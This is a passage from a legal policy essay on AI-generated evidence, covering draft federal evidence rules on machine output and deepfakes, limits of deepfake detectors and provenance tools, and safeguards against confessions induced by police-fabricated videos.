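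The Department of Justice would prefer not to have Rule 707. It told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that lawyers offering AI output without an expert was still a future problem, and that judges could already require an expert when needed. WLF (2026), from a pro-business legal foundation in Washington, agreed that lawyers should not be able to introduce unreliable output through a technician, but argued that the proposed text would not prevent this. It also objected that the term "machine-generated" did not single out AI and that borrowing Rule 702's standards might backfire. Other critics feared that the rule would give lawyers an official way to do without experts. At the committee's January 2026 hearing, one witness argued that the rule should set its own standards for machines instead of leaving readers to adapt language meant for people. Capra replied that the same output would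 then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

In May the committee rewrote the rule. The new draft covers "a product of artificial intelligence", and the lawyer offering it must show that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

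A lawyer offering machine-made evidence must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The lawyer must also give the other side reasonable notice. Facts that no one could sensibly dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps, are exempt.

This draft addresses most of the criticism about experts. It would also affect police work beyond face recognition. Federal courts treat interpreters as experts, so a detective who offered a software translation of a jail call would probably have to prove that the software translates reliably. In its explanatory note, the committee tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output, all of which would count against a product designed to discard drafts.

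Rule 707 would not stop a deepfake, however, because it applies only when a lawyer admits that AI produced the evidence.

### *State v. Puloka* and enhanced video

Some state judges have ruled on AI output without a rule written for it. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington judge refused to admit a phone video enhanced with AI. Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar, claimed self-defence, and a video editor working for the defence had sharpened the footage with commercial software. Nobody disputed that the original recording was genuine. The prosecution's expert explained that the sharpened version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of them.

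Washington judges admit evidence from a new scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept the method. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not accept this kind of AI enhancement. He also thought that arguing about it would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial. The ruling concerned reliability, and the original recording remained available as evidence. The same reasoning would apply if prosecutors offered an AI-sharpened image of a number plate against a defendant.

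No appeal court appears to have reviewed *Puloka*. Appellate judges have begun to deal with related problems, as in the Arizona decision on the Pelkey video. A New York appeal court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. The dissenting judge objected that the majority was requiring every party who offers a video to prove that it is not fake.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

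The committee's draft Rule 901(c) tries to avoid the result the New York dissenter feared by dividing the burden of proof. It works in two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, "must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication".
2. If that party succeeds, the judge may admit the item only if the side offering it shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

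The challenger must normally give notice before trial. The rule would also cover items that need no authenticating witness, such as newspapers.

Suppose prosecutors in the robbery case offer a shop video that appears to show the partner at the till. If he merely says it's a deepfake, the shop assistant's recognition is still enough to authenticate it. If he produces phone records that put him across town and shows that the police received the clip from an anonymous account, a reasonable jury could find that someone had fabricated it. The assistant's testimony would no longer be enough, because she could be just as sure about a fake. Prosecutors would need stronger evidence, such as the shop's original recording. If the judge then admitted the video, the partner could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

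Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how anyone could complete the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that other signs could suffice, such as the device a file came from or its position among genuine files. Judge Jesse Furman, the chair, thought a defendant might succeed simply by swearing that he was not the man in the video. If a sworn denial is enough, a guilty defendant can make the prosecution prove that every recording is genuine. If it isn't, the rule doesn't help an innocent defendant who has only his own word, and it mainly protects people who can afford an investigator.

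Several members doubted that the rule was necessary. They said that judges have long handled forgery and that presenting fabricated evidence is a crime. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft before the problem arrived.

Both sides cited a survey of all federal trial judges. About 45 percent replied, and only 15 of those 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82 percent would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. The low number of challenges is good evidence that lawyers rarely make them but poor evidence that fakes are rare, because nobody challenges a fake they don't suspect. The committee learned of the Texas informant only because one judge mentioned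 the case in the survey.

The committee decided not to recommend either rule. It planned to keep refining Rule 901(c) and hold it in reserve until deepfakes became a real problem in court. The proposals that U.S. Courts (2026) published in August include changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902, but neither AI rule. The Rule 104 change would make proof by a preponderance the default for admitting evidence "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901 provides otherwise, so the low threshold for authentication would remain.

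*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the two rules were needed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned around the same time that courts may be unable to spot deepfakes reliably. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. No vote to abandon it has come to light.

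Holding a rule in reserve has a drawback, because federal rulemaking is slow. Furman calculated that Rule 901(c) could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published it this summer. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away. Ontario may move sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that a committee there was drafting rules on AI evidence and deepfakes for civil cases only and expected to have a text in November.

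### What a detector's answer is worth

A deepfake detector is an AI model trained on real and generated files to pick out statistical traces that image or audio generators leave behind. It gives each new file a score, but the score doesn't show whether the event happened. The detector often misses the output of generators released after its training, and it may flag genuine files that a phone or website has compressed.

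A deepfake detector has the same weakness as a lie detector used mostly on honest people, because many of its alarms will be false if most files are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of contested exhibits are fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine files. Out of 1,000 exhibits, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
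|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Genuine | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged exhibits are fake, or 28 percent. A lawyer who told the jury that the detector was "95 percent accurate" would give most jurors a very different impression. A flag arguably should not satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c), because it leaves fabrication less likely than not. If a judge reached the second step, the flagged exhibit would still be 72 percent likely to be authentic, and so admissible, unless other evidence pointed to a fake. The detector is much more reliable when it does not flag an exhibit, since only one of the 932 unflagged exhibits is fake, but that assumes it catches 95 percent of fakes from whichever generator someone used.

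Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested whether requiring detectors to agree would improve detection. The test used 2,000 fakes posted on X in the week after OpenAI released its GPT-Image-2 generator and 2,000 genuine old photographs from Flickr. One detector, trained on 2.7 million images, wrongly flagged one genuine photograph but caught only 7.5 percent of the fakes. Another caught 85 percent of the fakes but wrongly flagged 17 percent of the genuine photographs.

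On a subset of 400 images, Ali combined four detectors with a check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that some generators add. The last column below shows what the results would imply if, as before, 2 percent of exhibits were fake.

| Rule for calling an image fake | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged exhibit is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five methods | 98% | 28% | 7% |
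| At least two | 91.5% | 2% | 48% |
| At least three | 69% | None of 200 | 43% or more |

Requiring a second method to agree removes most false detections and loses few true ones, because the methods make different mistakes. If two detectors had learned from the same images and erred on the same files, the second would add nothing. The last row gives a range because a test on 200 genuine images cannot rule out a false alarm rate as high as 1.8 percent.

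In the paper's tests, one commercial detector, Hive, did better alone than the rule requiring three methods to agree, catching 84 percent of the fakes without flagging any genuine image. But Hive appeared to have been updated to recognise GPT-Image-2, and a court will rarely know which generator someone used. The genuine photographs also dated from 2004 to 2014, so the detectors may have been partly telling old pictures from new ones, and their false alarm rate on recent phone footage could be higher. Ali tested only still images.

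The 28 percent figure in the top row shows the risk of detector shopping. A lawyer who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can run it through five methods and has better than a one in four chance that at least one will label it fake. A prosecutor with a doubtful photograph can report only the result from a detector that misses most fakes. Courts could prevent both by requiring the parties to choose several detectors of different designs and set how many must agree before running any of them, and then to disclose every result. If enough detectors labeled a file fake, that would justify investigating where it came from but would not establish that it is fake.

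### What a file's history can prove

Provenance records approach the problem from the other side, but the main tools prove less than a jury might assume.

| Tool | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short code computed from the whole file | The file has not changed since someone computed the code | Says nothing about whether the file was genuine at that point |
| C2PA credential, a signed record of origin and edits | Which device or program made the file and what later programs did to it | Websites often strip it, and it cannot show that the filmed event was real |
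| Watermark such as SynthID | A participating generator made the image | Absent from images by other generators and from older ones |

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, points out that a wholly synthetic file can have a flawless record of preservation after its creation. Similarly, a camera that films a deepfake playing on a screen could attach a valid credential to the recording, but the credential would prove only that the camera filmed a screen.

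Missing records are also weak evidence of fabrication. None of Ali's generated images still had C2PA data, because X removes it from uploaded pictures. Ali found the SynthID watermark on 36 of the 200 generated images checked for it and on none of the genuine ones. No image posted before 25 April 2026 carried the watermark, so OpenAI seems to have switched it on a few days after launching the generator. A watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image is synthetic, but a missing one is little evidence that it is genuine.

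When the police hold a file, it also matters who computed its hash. A hash that an officer computes on the day he collects a video can reveal later tampering by others. If the defence suspects the police themselves, it needs a hash computed before they collected the video, for example by the shop that supplied it or a cloud storage company.

### Synthetic doubt

Fakes also make genuine recordings easier to deny, an effect called the liar's dividend. Dashti studies this problem at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes and often relies on videos from social media. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order can say that someone cloned his voice. He may gain even if the judges don't believe him, because the claim delays the case and forces the prosecution to pay for experts. Dashti calls such an objection "synthetic doubt". It concerns a single exhibit, while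 reasonable doubt concerns the whole case. The ICC has not yet had to rule on such an objection.

Dashti proposes that the side offering a digital item should first give a basic account of its origin. Anyone who objects would then have to give a concrete reason to doubt that particular item, and the judges would scrutinize the item as closely as that reason warrants. This could conflict with the court's founding treaty, which forbids imposing on the accused any "reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". Dashti responds that the accused has to explain the objection but never has to prove that the item is fake.

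That threshold is lower than the one in draft Rule 901(c), which requires evidence of fabrication at the outset. The difference matters most to poor defendants, whose lawyers may be unable to get the original devices, platform records and laboratory work that authenticating a file can require. If a court must have evidence of fabrication before it allows an inquiry, a fake may go unexamined.

Courts in North America have already rejected some general claims that evidence could be fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that an Ontario judge in *R v Medow* (2025) accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. In 2019 an American appeal court upheld a decision to exclude a defence demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because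 nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. In a civil case, *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a verdict for the defence because its lawyer had told jurors, without evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Practice varies, though. Mitchell describes a court that let a defence lawyer ask an agent whether AI had manipulated a video, although the lawyer could offer no support for the theory.

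Police deepfakes would weaken the best answer to these claims, which is that the objector has no reason to suspect this particular recording. If a department lawfully showed suspects fabricated videos, a defendant could point out that the officers who produced the footage in his case had the software, had pictures of his face, and had made fakes of other people. He could also cite *Patton*, in which a staged police tape reached a jury, to show that such material does not always stay in the interview room. *Medow* might have been decided differently on those facts, and a judge would find it harder to dismiss as irrelevant a demonstration of how police make fakes.

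In the base rate example, if the department's practice led a judge to think that 10 percent of its contested exhibits were fake, instead of 2 percent, an exhibit flagged by the same detector would be 68 percent likely to be fake. Prosecutors would then lose under Rule 901(c) unless they had other proof. This could happen even if the police had never altered a trial exhibit, because the judge's estimate depends on what the department is willing to do. Some genuine footage of guilty people would be excluded as a result.

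### Forged photographs, trust and the judge's role

Legal scholars disagree about whether machine-made evidence calls for new rules. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, assume the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing to make and no test can identify them. They still expect courts to cope, because courts have always dealt with lying witnesses and, from the early twentieth century, with doctored photographs. On their account, the adversarial process protected trials. Each side probed where the other's evidence came from and whether it fitted everything else, and jurors learned not to take pictures at face value. On this view, proposals that depend on detectors are a mistake, since detectors will eventually fail.

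Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt, also opposes new rules, but his argument centres on trust. Vanderbilt Law School's *Evidence and the Deepfake Problem* summarises his view that people give each kind of evidence a starting level of trust according to how easy it is to forge, so banknotes start with more trust than spoken claims. Deepfakes lower the starting level for video. Early courts treated a photograph as an illustration of what a witness said, with no value of its own. Cheng thinks this theory, which always fitted photographs badly, will fit video well once anyone can fake it. He worries more that people who distrust each other's institutions will not agree on how much trust each kind of evidence should start with.

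Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, proposed in 2023 that the judge alone should decide whether contested audiovisual evidence is authentic, and that jurors should accept the decision. Her proposal goes further than the draft Rule 901(c), which leaves jurors free to disagree with the judge. It would stop lawyers from raising baseless doubts about authenticity at trial, but if the judge was wrong, the defendant could not contest the decision before the jury.

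The case for adversarial testing is strongest when the two sides can investigate each other on roughly equal terms. If two companies dispute a recorded phone call, each has its own records and can demand the other's. A defendant facing police footage usually lacks the original file, the camera, and access to the system that stored the file. Much of the context that Diamantis and colleagues want jurors to weigh, such as the evidence log and the officer's account of the arrest, also comes from the police. If the defendant pleads guilty, the footage never undergoes adversarial testing.

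Cheng's approach explains well why police forgery is harmful, since a department that fakes evidence lowers the starting trust in everything it produces. But under this approach a video is only as credible as the witness who vouches for it, so body-camera footage would be only as credible as the officer's word, which would defeat much of the purpose of recording arrests and interrogations.

Giving the decision to a judge fits police evidence better, because a judge can order the department to hand over the original file and the records of its software before the defendant has to decide on a plea. But under the draft Rule 901(c), the judge would begin only after the defendant had produced evidence of fabrication, which may exist only in police files. Dashti's sequence makes more sense for recordings that the police made or held. The prosecution first accounts for the file's history, and the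 defendant then needs only a concrete reason to question it. Delfino's idea of binding the jury to the judge's decision should not apply here, because if the judge wrongly believed the police, the defendant could not persuade the jury otherwise.

The objection to special treatment for police evidence is that officers seldom try to pass off a fake at trial. One member of the rules committee argued that defendants were more likely to do it, for instance by faking a damning video of a witness who had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. That may well be right, but the Texas informant fooled the government as well as the grand jury, so an honest prosecutor can present a fake too. A dishonest officer could forge a file's history along with the file, so the most valuable originals are the ones the police never controlled, such as the copy on the shop's own recorder.

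## Safeguards between the interview room and the verdict

Rules on authenticity protect a defendant at trial, but the partner in the robbery case may never go to trial. Suppose the AI-generated video leads him to confess, and soon afterward the prosecutor offers him three years in prison, instead of a possible ten, if he pleads guilty within a week. His lawyer has a signed confession and doesn't know the police made the video. American law has several safeguards against unreliable confessions, but most apply only after that week has passed.

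### Recording the whole interrogation

Every later check on a confession depends on knowing what happened in the room. In 1985, Alaska's highest court ordered police to record interrogations. Garrett's *Jurisdictions that Record Police Interrogations* (2024) lists 30 states, the District of Columbia and the federal agencies as having a rule or policy on recording by August 2024. The list omits Delaware, which has a recording statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Electronic recording requirement*, so the total is at least 31 states.

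The recording rules in eight of the states on Garrett's list cover all crimes, while those in Kansas, Ohio, Oklahoma and Vermont cover only homicides and sexual offences. Many states excuse a failure to record if the equipment breaks. The rules also tend to apply only to suspects in custody, so an officer who tells a suspect that he is free to leave may be able to question him off camera.

Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which 61 police investigators questioned men about a staged crime. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the officers. Officers who knew did less to play down the crime, and the men they questioned thought these officers tried less hard to get a confession. In another experiment, officers questioned innocent people and then wrote reports that left out many of their tactics. People who read the reports were more likely to think the suspects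 guilty than people who read transcripts.

The third experiment tested the police objection that suspects will stop talking if they know about the camera. Researchers working with a small city's police told some of 122 real suspects about the camera but not the others. None of the informed suspects refused to continue, and they were as likely as the others to waive their rights and to confess. This is good evidence against the objection, though it comes from a single department.

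The camera's position also affects how people judge an interrogation. In experiments by Daniel Lassiter, people who saw only the suspect thought the questioning was less coercive than people who saw mainly the interrogator did, and trial judges showed a similar bias.

Hawaii's police had a policy of recording interrogations, but they did not record Charles Zuffante's. Police in Kona arrested him in October 2021 after stopping his girlfriend's car and finding methamphetamine in it. A detective questioned him the next day in a room with a camera that the detective later called "inoperable", took no notes, and wrote a report a week afterwards. At trial the detective testified that Zuffante had said "all the meth was his". Zuffante called out "That's a lie" from the defence table and then denied making the statement in his own testimony. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to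 20 years.

Hawaii's highest court threw out Charles Zuffante's conviction in *State of Hawai‘i v. Charles Zuffante* (2025). Justice Todd Eddins wrote that without a recording, a defendant must either give up his right not to testify or leave the officer's account unchallenged. Police in Hawaii must now record every interrogation at a station, and interrogations elsewhere when feasible. Bolts' *Hawaii Supreme Court Expands Rights of Defendants, and Once Again Rebukes SCOTUS* counts Hawaii as the ninth state to require recording regardless of the suspected crime. According to Schwartzberg's *Hawaii Supreme Court Announces State Constitution Requires Law Enforcement to Record All Custodial Interrogations*, Hawaii judges must exclude unrecorded statements but need not exclude other evidence that the statements led police to.

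A similar penalty failed in New Hampshire. As introduced, the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1236* (2026) would have required judges to presume unrecorded statements inadmissible unless police gave a reasonable justification. The House passed the bill in March 2026, but the version the governor signed, *HB1236-FN* (2026), deals with body cameras in county jails.

A recording of the partner's interview would show an officer playing a video, but not that the video was fake. His lawyer might still suspect that it was if the prosecutor had no copy, because a genuine video would be among the prosecution's best leads. But the lawyer would have to obtain and watch the interview recording before the offer expires. Logan cites a study that found defence lawyers often fail to examine the electronic evidence prosecutors give them, partly because they have too many cases.

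### The suppression hearing

In *Lego v. Twomey* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors at a suppression hearing must prove that a confession was voluntary by at least a preponderance of the evidence. Two critics Logan quotes say this standard requires a judge to be only slightly more confident than if she had flipped a coin. Some states, including Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Jersey, require stronger proof. Logan doubts that a higher standard would help much against police lies about evidence, since most courts don't consider such lies coercive.

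*Promoting Accuracy in the Use of Confession Evidence* (Leo, Neufeld and colleagues, 2013) reports that judges rarely exclude confessions. It cites Garrett's study of about 40 people who confessed and were later cleared by DNA tests. Almost all had argued that police coerced them, and every trial judge had ruled against them. This sample makes hearings look worse than they are, because innocent suspects whose confessions were excluded would often have gone free and so would not be in it.

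Many of those judges supported their rulings by pointing out how reliable the confession seemed, although the voluntariness test is not supposed to depend on reliability. The convincing details of a false confession can therefore help get it admitted, even though its falsehood is not a ground for excluding it.

### Contamination and corroboration

Those details often come from the police. In January 1987, detectives in Pennsylvania questioned Bruce Godschalk for about three hours about two rapes and recorded only the confession at the end. It included facts the police had never published, such as that one victim had been reading a magazine in bed. The prosecutor told the jury that nobody could have guessed so much. Godschalk said the detectives had claimed to have his fingerprints and a witness, and that their leading questions had let him work out the details. He spent 15 years in prison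 before DNA tests cleared him in 2002. Kassin and colleagues quote the district attorney, who at first rejected the results: "I trust my detective and my tape-recorded confession."

A confession can also change evidence that seems independent of it. Kassin and colleagues describe several experiments:

- **Eyewitnesses.** People watched a staged theft and picked someone from a line-up that did not include the thief. A week later, when they heard that another person in the line-up had confessed, many confidently switched to that person.
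- **Handwriting.** People who heard that a suspect had confessed and then retracted it were more likely to decide, wrongly, that his writing matched a bank robber's note.
- **Alibis.** When researchers accused a woman of stealing money from the next office, 95 percent of the people who had been with her vouched for her if they heard she denied it. Only 45 percent did so if they heard she had confessed.

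Background information about a suspect can bias even trained examiners. In a small study, fingerprint experts reversed 17 percent of their own earlier, correct judgements after receiving misleading information of this kind. An analysis of DNA exonerations found several kinds of faulty evidence in 78 percent of cases with a false confession, and the confession usually came first.

Suppose the shop assistant was unsure about the partner and identified him only after a detective mentioned his confession. The file now contains two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the fake video. If she would have identified anyone she was told had confessed, her identification has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the confession.

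American corroboration rules rarely catch this. Under the corpus delicti ("body of the crime") rule, prosecutors may use a confession only if other evidence shows that the crime happened. The rule could have protected Thomas Perez, whose father was alive, but it can't help the partner, because the robbery did happen. Some states instead require substantial independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy. Eve Primus, a law professor whom Logan quotes, calls such rules "impotent in practice".

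A better corroboration rule would take into account when each piece of evidence was collected and what the person who supplied it knew. The shop assistant's identification supports the confession if she made it beforehand, but may only reflect the confession if she made it afterwards. Police could avoid most of this problem by not telling witnesses and forensic examiners about a confession, as Kassin and colleagues recommend.

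### A hearing on reliability

Leo and colleagues want judges to decide before trial whether a confession is reliable enough for a jury to hear. *Connelly* allows this because it left reliability to state rules of evidence. Leo has long argued that a judge should ask whether the suspect knew unpublished facts that he could not have guessed or learned from the police, whether he led police to new evidence, and how well his story fits the known facts.

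Such a hearing would have caught some of the false confessions in Garrett's study, most of which contradicted evidence that the police already had. It would probably not have caught Godschalk's, because the only tape began after the questioning had ended and so no judge could check where he had learned the details. A reliability hearing therefore needs a complete recording. This matters more with deepfakes, because a fake video of the robbery can show the suspect the store's layout even if the detective never mentions it.

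Prosecutors can object that judges would be doing the jury's work and that the extra hearings would burden the police. Leo and colleagues reply that judges already screen eyewitness identifications, children's testimony and scientific evidence for reliability, and that courts could add the new inquiry to the suppression hearings they already hold. These replies answer the procedural objections well, but they don't show that judges would be good at assessing whether a confession is reliable. In one experiment, neither students nor police investigators could reliably tell prisoners' true confessions from ones the prisoners had invented. Judges would have the rest of the case file, which should help, but how much is unknown.

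### Experts and jury instructions

Jurors find it hard to disregard a confession. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 83 samples, which found that jurors gave coerced confessions less weight than other confessions but still convicted more often than with no confession. In an earlier mock trial, people read that a detective had displayed his gun during the interrogation. They called the confession involuntary and thought it had not influenced them, but they convicted more often because of it, even when the judge told them to disregard coerced confessions. Experienced judges made much the same mistake in a later study.

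Jury instructions are a weak safeguard. Connecticut judges have told jurors to consider whether police deceit overbore the suspect's will, and in Massachusetts a defendant can ask for a warning about unrecorded statements. Neither instruction helps if nobody in the courtroom knows that the video police showed the suspect was fake.

Expert testimony seems to do more. William Woody and colleagues found that people were less likely to convict after an expert explained how false evidence can lead to false confessions. More research is needed on whether this testimony helps jurors separate true confessions from false ones or simply makes them doubt every confession. Logan, relying on Garrett's *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, reports that judges are divided on whether to allow it.

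The partner would need a different kind of expert to prove that the video was fake. Logan writes that a digital forensic analysis typically costs $5,000 to $15,000 and sometimes more than $100,000. Public defenders represent about 80 percent of felony defendants in large state courts, and few defenders can spend that much on one client.

An appeal offers little more protection. In *Fulminante*, the Supreme Court held that an appeal court may uphold a conviction even though the trial judge wrongly admitted a coerced confession, if the court considers the error harmless.

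### Guilty pleas

About 97 percent of American convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials. In a study that Kassin and colleagues describe, 97 to 100 percent of suspects who had made partial or full confessions later pleaded guilty, compared with about 70 percent of those who had denied the crime to police. Part of the difference may be that police had stronger evidence against those who confessed.

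Lawyers' advice also depends on whether the prosecution can use the confession. Researchers gave practising defence lawyers a hypothetical case with weak evidence. When the client had not confessed, 3 percent recommended a plea. When he had confessed, 10 percent recommended one if a judge had excluded the confession and 39 percent if the judge had admitted it. The partner's lawyer has to give advice before any judge has ruled on the confession.

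Before accepting a guilty plea, a judge must find some factual basis for it and check that the defendant is acting voluntarily. Logan explains that judges often rely on the prosecutor's summary of the facts. The Supreme Court has upheld a guilty plea by a defendant who said that a coerced confession had led to it. Plea agreements often include a waiver of the right to appeal, and nearly two-thirds of those in a sample of federal cases did.

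Prosecutors may not have to tell a defendant before a plea that police used a fake video in the interrogation. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), federal prosecutors offered Angela Ruiz a shorter sentence on a drug charge if she gave up her right to impeachment evidence, information that would undermine the prosecution's witnesses. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a plea, because it bears on whether a trial is fair, not on whether a plea is voluntary.

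State and lower federal courts disagree about whether *Ruiz* also covers exculpatory evidence, which tends to show that the defendant is innocent. A prosecutor would probably call the fake video impeachment evidence, since it weakens the confession without showing that the partner was somewhere else. The defendant's lawyer could reply that the confession may be the prosecution's whole case, so anything that destroys its value is exculpatory. No court appears to have decided this question.

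Joseph Buffey pleaded guilty under similar pressure. After an elderly woman was robbed and sexually assaulted in West Virginia in 2001, Buffey, aged 19, confessed to police. The prosecutor offered him a plea deal with a deadline, and his lawyer, who expected any later offer to be worse, advised him to accept. Neither Buffey nor his lawyer knew that the state had DNA results that excluded him. At the plea hearing, Buffey told the judge that he had broken into the woman's house, robbed her and raped her.

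In 2015 West Virginia's highest court let Buffey withdraw his guilty plea because prosecutors had withheld DNA test results. By then the tests had identified another man, but the prosecutor still threatened to try Buffey again. Buffey accepted a new deal, pleading guilty while maintaining his innocence, and was released for time served. He has never been officially exonerated and cannot claim statutory compensation.

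Buffey's case shows that a false confession can go uncorrected despite a lawyer, a judge and a laboratory test that contradicted it. But it is only a partial precedent for the partner's case, because DNA that excludes a man from a rape is plainly exculpatory, while a court that followed West Virginia's rule might still class a fake video as impeachment evidence.

Research supports earlier disclosure. Logan cites work by Samantha Luna and Allison Redlich suggesting that both guilty and innocent people are more likely to plead guilty when they lack access to exculpatory information. This lack of access may harm innocent defendants more, because they know less about the crime than the person who committed it and so are less likely to spot errors in the evidence.

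### Testing the safeguards on the partner's case

The table applies each safeguard to the same facts: a generated video, a confession, and a plea offer that expires in a week.

| Safeguard | Does it work if the defence does not know of the fake? | Does it work if the case ends in a plea? | Does it survive better fakes? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the whole interrogation | Partly: it shows that police played a video | Only if the lawyer watches it in time | Yes, as proof of what police showed him | Judges where they exclude unrecorded statements, otherwise police managers |
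| Suppression hearing | Only on other grounds, such as threats | No, unless the judge rules before the deadline | Only if police admit the fake or records reveal it | The judge, if the defence asks |
| Corroboration rule | Yes, but any real robbery satisfies the usual version | Rarely: the judge needs only some factual basis | Yes, because nobody has to detect the fake | The judge |
| Reliability hearing | Partly: his story may contradict other evidence | No, unless the judge rules before the deadline | Less well, because a detailed fake teaches him more | The judge, in a state that adopts it |
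| Expert testimony | No for a forensic expert; a psychologist has less to explain | No | A forensic expert's does not; a psychologist's does | The defence pays, and the judge may refuse |
| Jury instruction | No | No | Yes, if jurors know of the fake | The judge |

No existing safeguard reliably protects a defendant who doesn't know about the fake and pleads guilty within a week. Fairer hearings or cheaper experts would not change that, because he needs the information before he decides how to plead.

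### What a log could add

A spoken lie leaves no trace unless someone records the conversation, but software that generates a video creates a file. Police departments could require the software to log each fabrication along with the instructions that produced it, the officer's name, the case number and a hash of the file. Nobody appears to have tested such a log for police fabrications, so the evidence for it is indirect. The experiment in which officers behaved better when they knew about a camera suggests that records change conduct.

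Washington State's rules on interrogation recordings are a possible model. MRSC's *New Recording and Disclosure Requirements for Certain Law Enforcement Interrogations* explains that agencies must have a process for preserving the chain of custody and may need to keep recordings for the length of any resulting sentence. A log should be kept at least as long, since Godschalk waited 15 years for the evidence that cleared him.

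The log would not stop a dishonest detective from making a deepfake on his own phone, and police could object that it only gives honest officers paperwork. But combined with a recording of the interview, the log would make his conduct easier to detect. Someone could compare each exhibit the suspect saw with the log and the list of real evidence. A video in neither would prove that the detective broke the rule, without the need for a deepfake detector.

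### Disclosure before any plea

Prosecutors should have to tell the defence about every logged fabrication before they make a plea offer, and no deadline should start until they do. Logan points out that some laws already require the authorities to disclose their use of facial recognition, devices that imitate phone masts, and eyewitness identifications. The evidence for disclosure is stronger than the evidence for logging, because Luna and Redlich studied how information affects plea decisions and Buffey's case shows what can happen when it is withheld, although neither the study nor the case involved a deepfake.

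Through disclosure, the partner would learn that his friend had not accused him, but the prosecution would still have the partner's confession. The survey of defence lawyers suggests that many would still advise him to plead guilty unless they expected a judge to exclude the confession.

Published court decisions have described forged evidence for decades, which weakens any police argument that disclosure would teach criminals to expect fake videos. Judges also can't review a tactic that works only while defence lawyers don't know about it. A log would limit the delay that prosecutors might complain about, because they would only have to attach a list. Some guilty people would reject reasonable offers, as prosecutors might also object, but the bargaining would be over evidence that the prosecution actually has.

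### Destroying or marking the file

Marking a fabrication is better than destroying it after the interview. Destroying it would prevent the leak into court files that worried the Florida judges in *Cayward*, but it would also eliminate the best evidence of what police did to the suspect. The software could embed a hidden watermark when it makes the file. The department could then keep one sealed original and add a visible label to every copy that leaves the interview room, including the copy on the interrogation recording.

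No one seems to have studied marked fabrications in police files, so the case for marking them rests on argument alone. Because watermarks can fail, marking should not replace the log. Marking protects the courts and the person the deepfake imitates, but not the suspect, who sees no label while deciding whether to confess.

### Exclusion as the penalty

Automatic penalties for breaking a procedural rule have a precedent in Alaska, where courts have excluded unrecorded statements since 1985 unless police had a good excuse. Texas has a closer model. A state statute bars illegally obtained evidence, so courts there may exclude a confession that police obtained by fraudulently altering a document. Judges can ask whether police broke the law without first deciding whether the forgery overcame the suspect's will. Nobody has measured how much the threat of exclusion deters officers from fabricating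 evidence.

Prosecutors have opposed rules like these. In 2014, Connecticut legislators considered a bill that would have presumed coercion whenever police knowingly presented a suspect with false evidence. The state's prosecutors persuaded them to let the courts decide case by case. That approach is reasonable for tactics that come to light, but a judge can't rule on a fake video unless someone discloses it.

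In the Zuffante case, the State of Hawaiʻi (2025) complained that the ACLU wanted the court to go "from zero to sixty" without showing that the harms it feared were happening in Hawaiʻi, and said that the question belonged to the legislature. The same objections could be raised about deepfakes, but few deepfakes would be discovered without a duty to disclose them. A legislature could begin by requiring logging and disclosure, which would be little burden to police who never use deepfakes.

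The strongest objection to exclusion is that it can free a guilty person because of an officer's mistake. Hawaii's rule reduces that risk by letting prosecutors use other evidence found through an unrecorded statement, and a legislature could also excuse minor errors in the log that did not mislead the defence. But under such a rule, a detective who wants to find a weapon could still show the suspect a fake video and lose only the confession.

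Excluding the confession would not by itself help a defendant who has already pleaded guilty. It could even give officers more reason to hide the fake, since they would know that disclosing it would get the confession excluded. A statute should therefore let a defendant withdraw his plea, without having to prove his innocence, if police showed him a fabrication and the prosecution did not disclose it. He should be able to do so even years later, because the fabrication may not be discovered until then, through the log or the officer.
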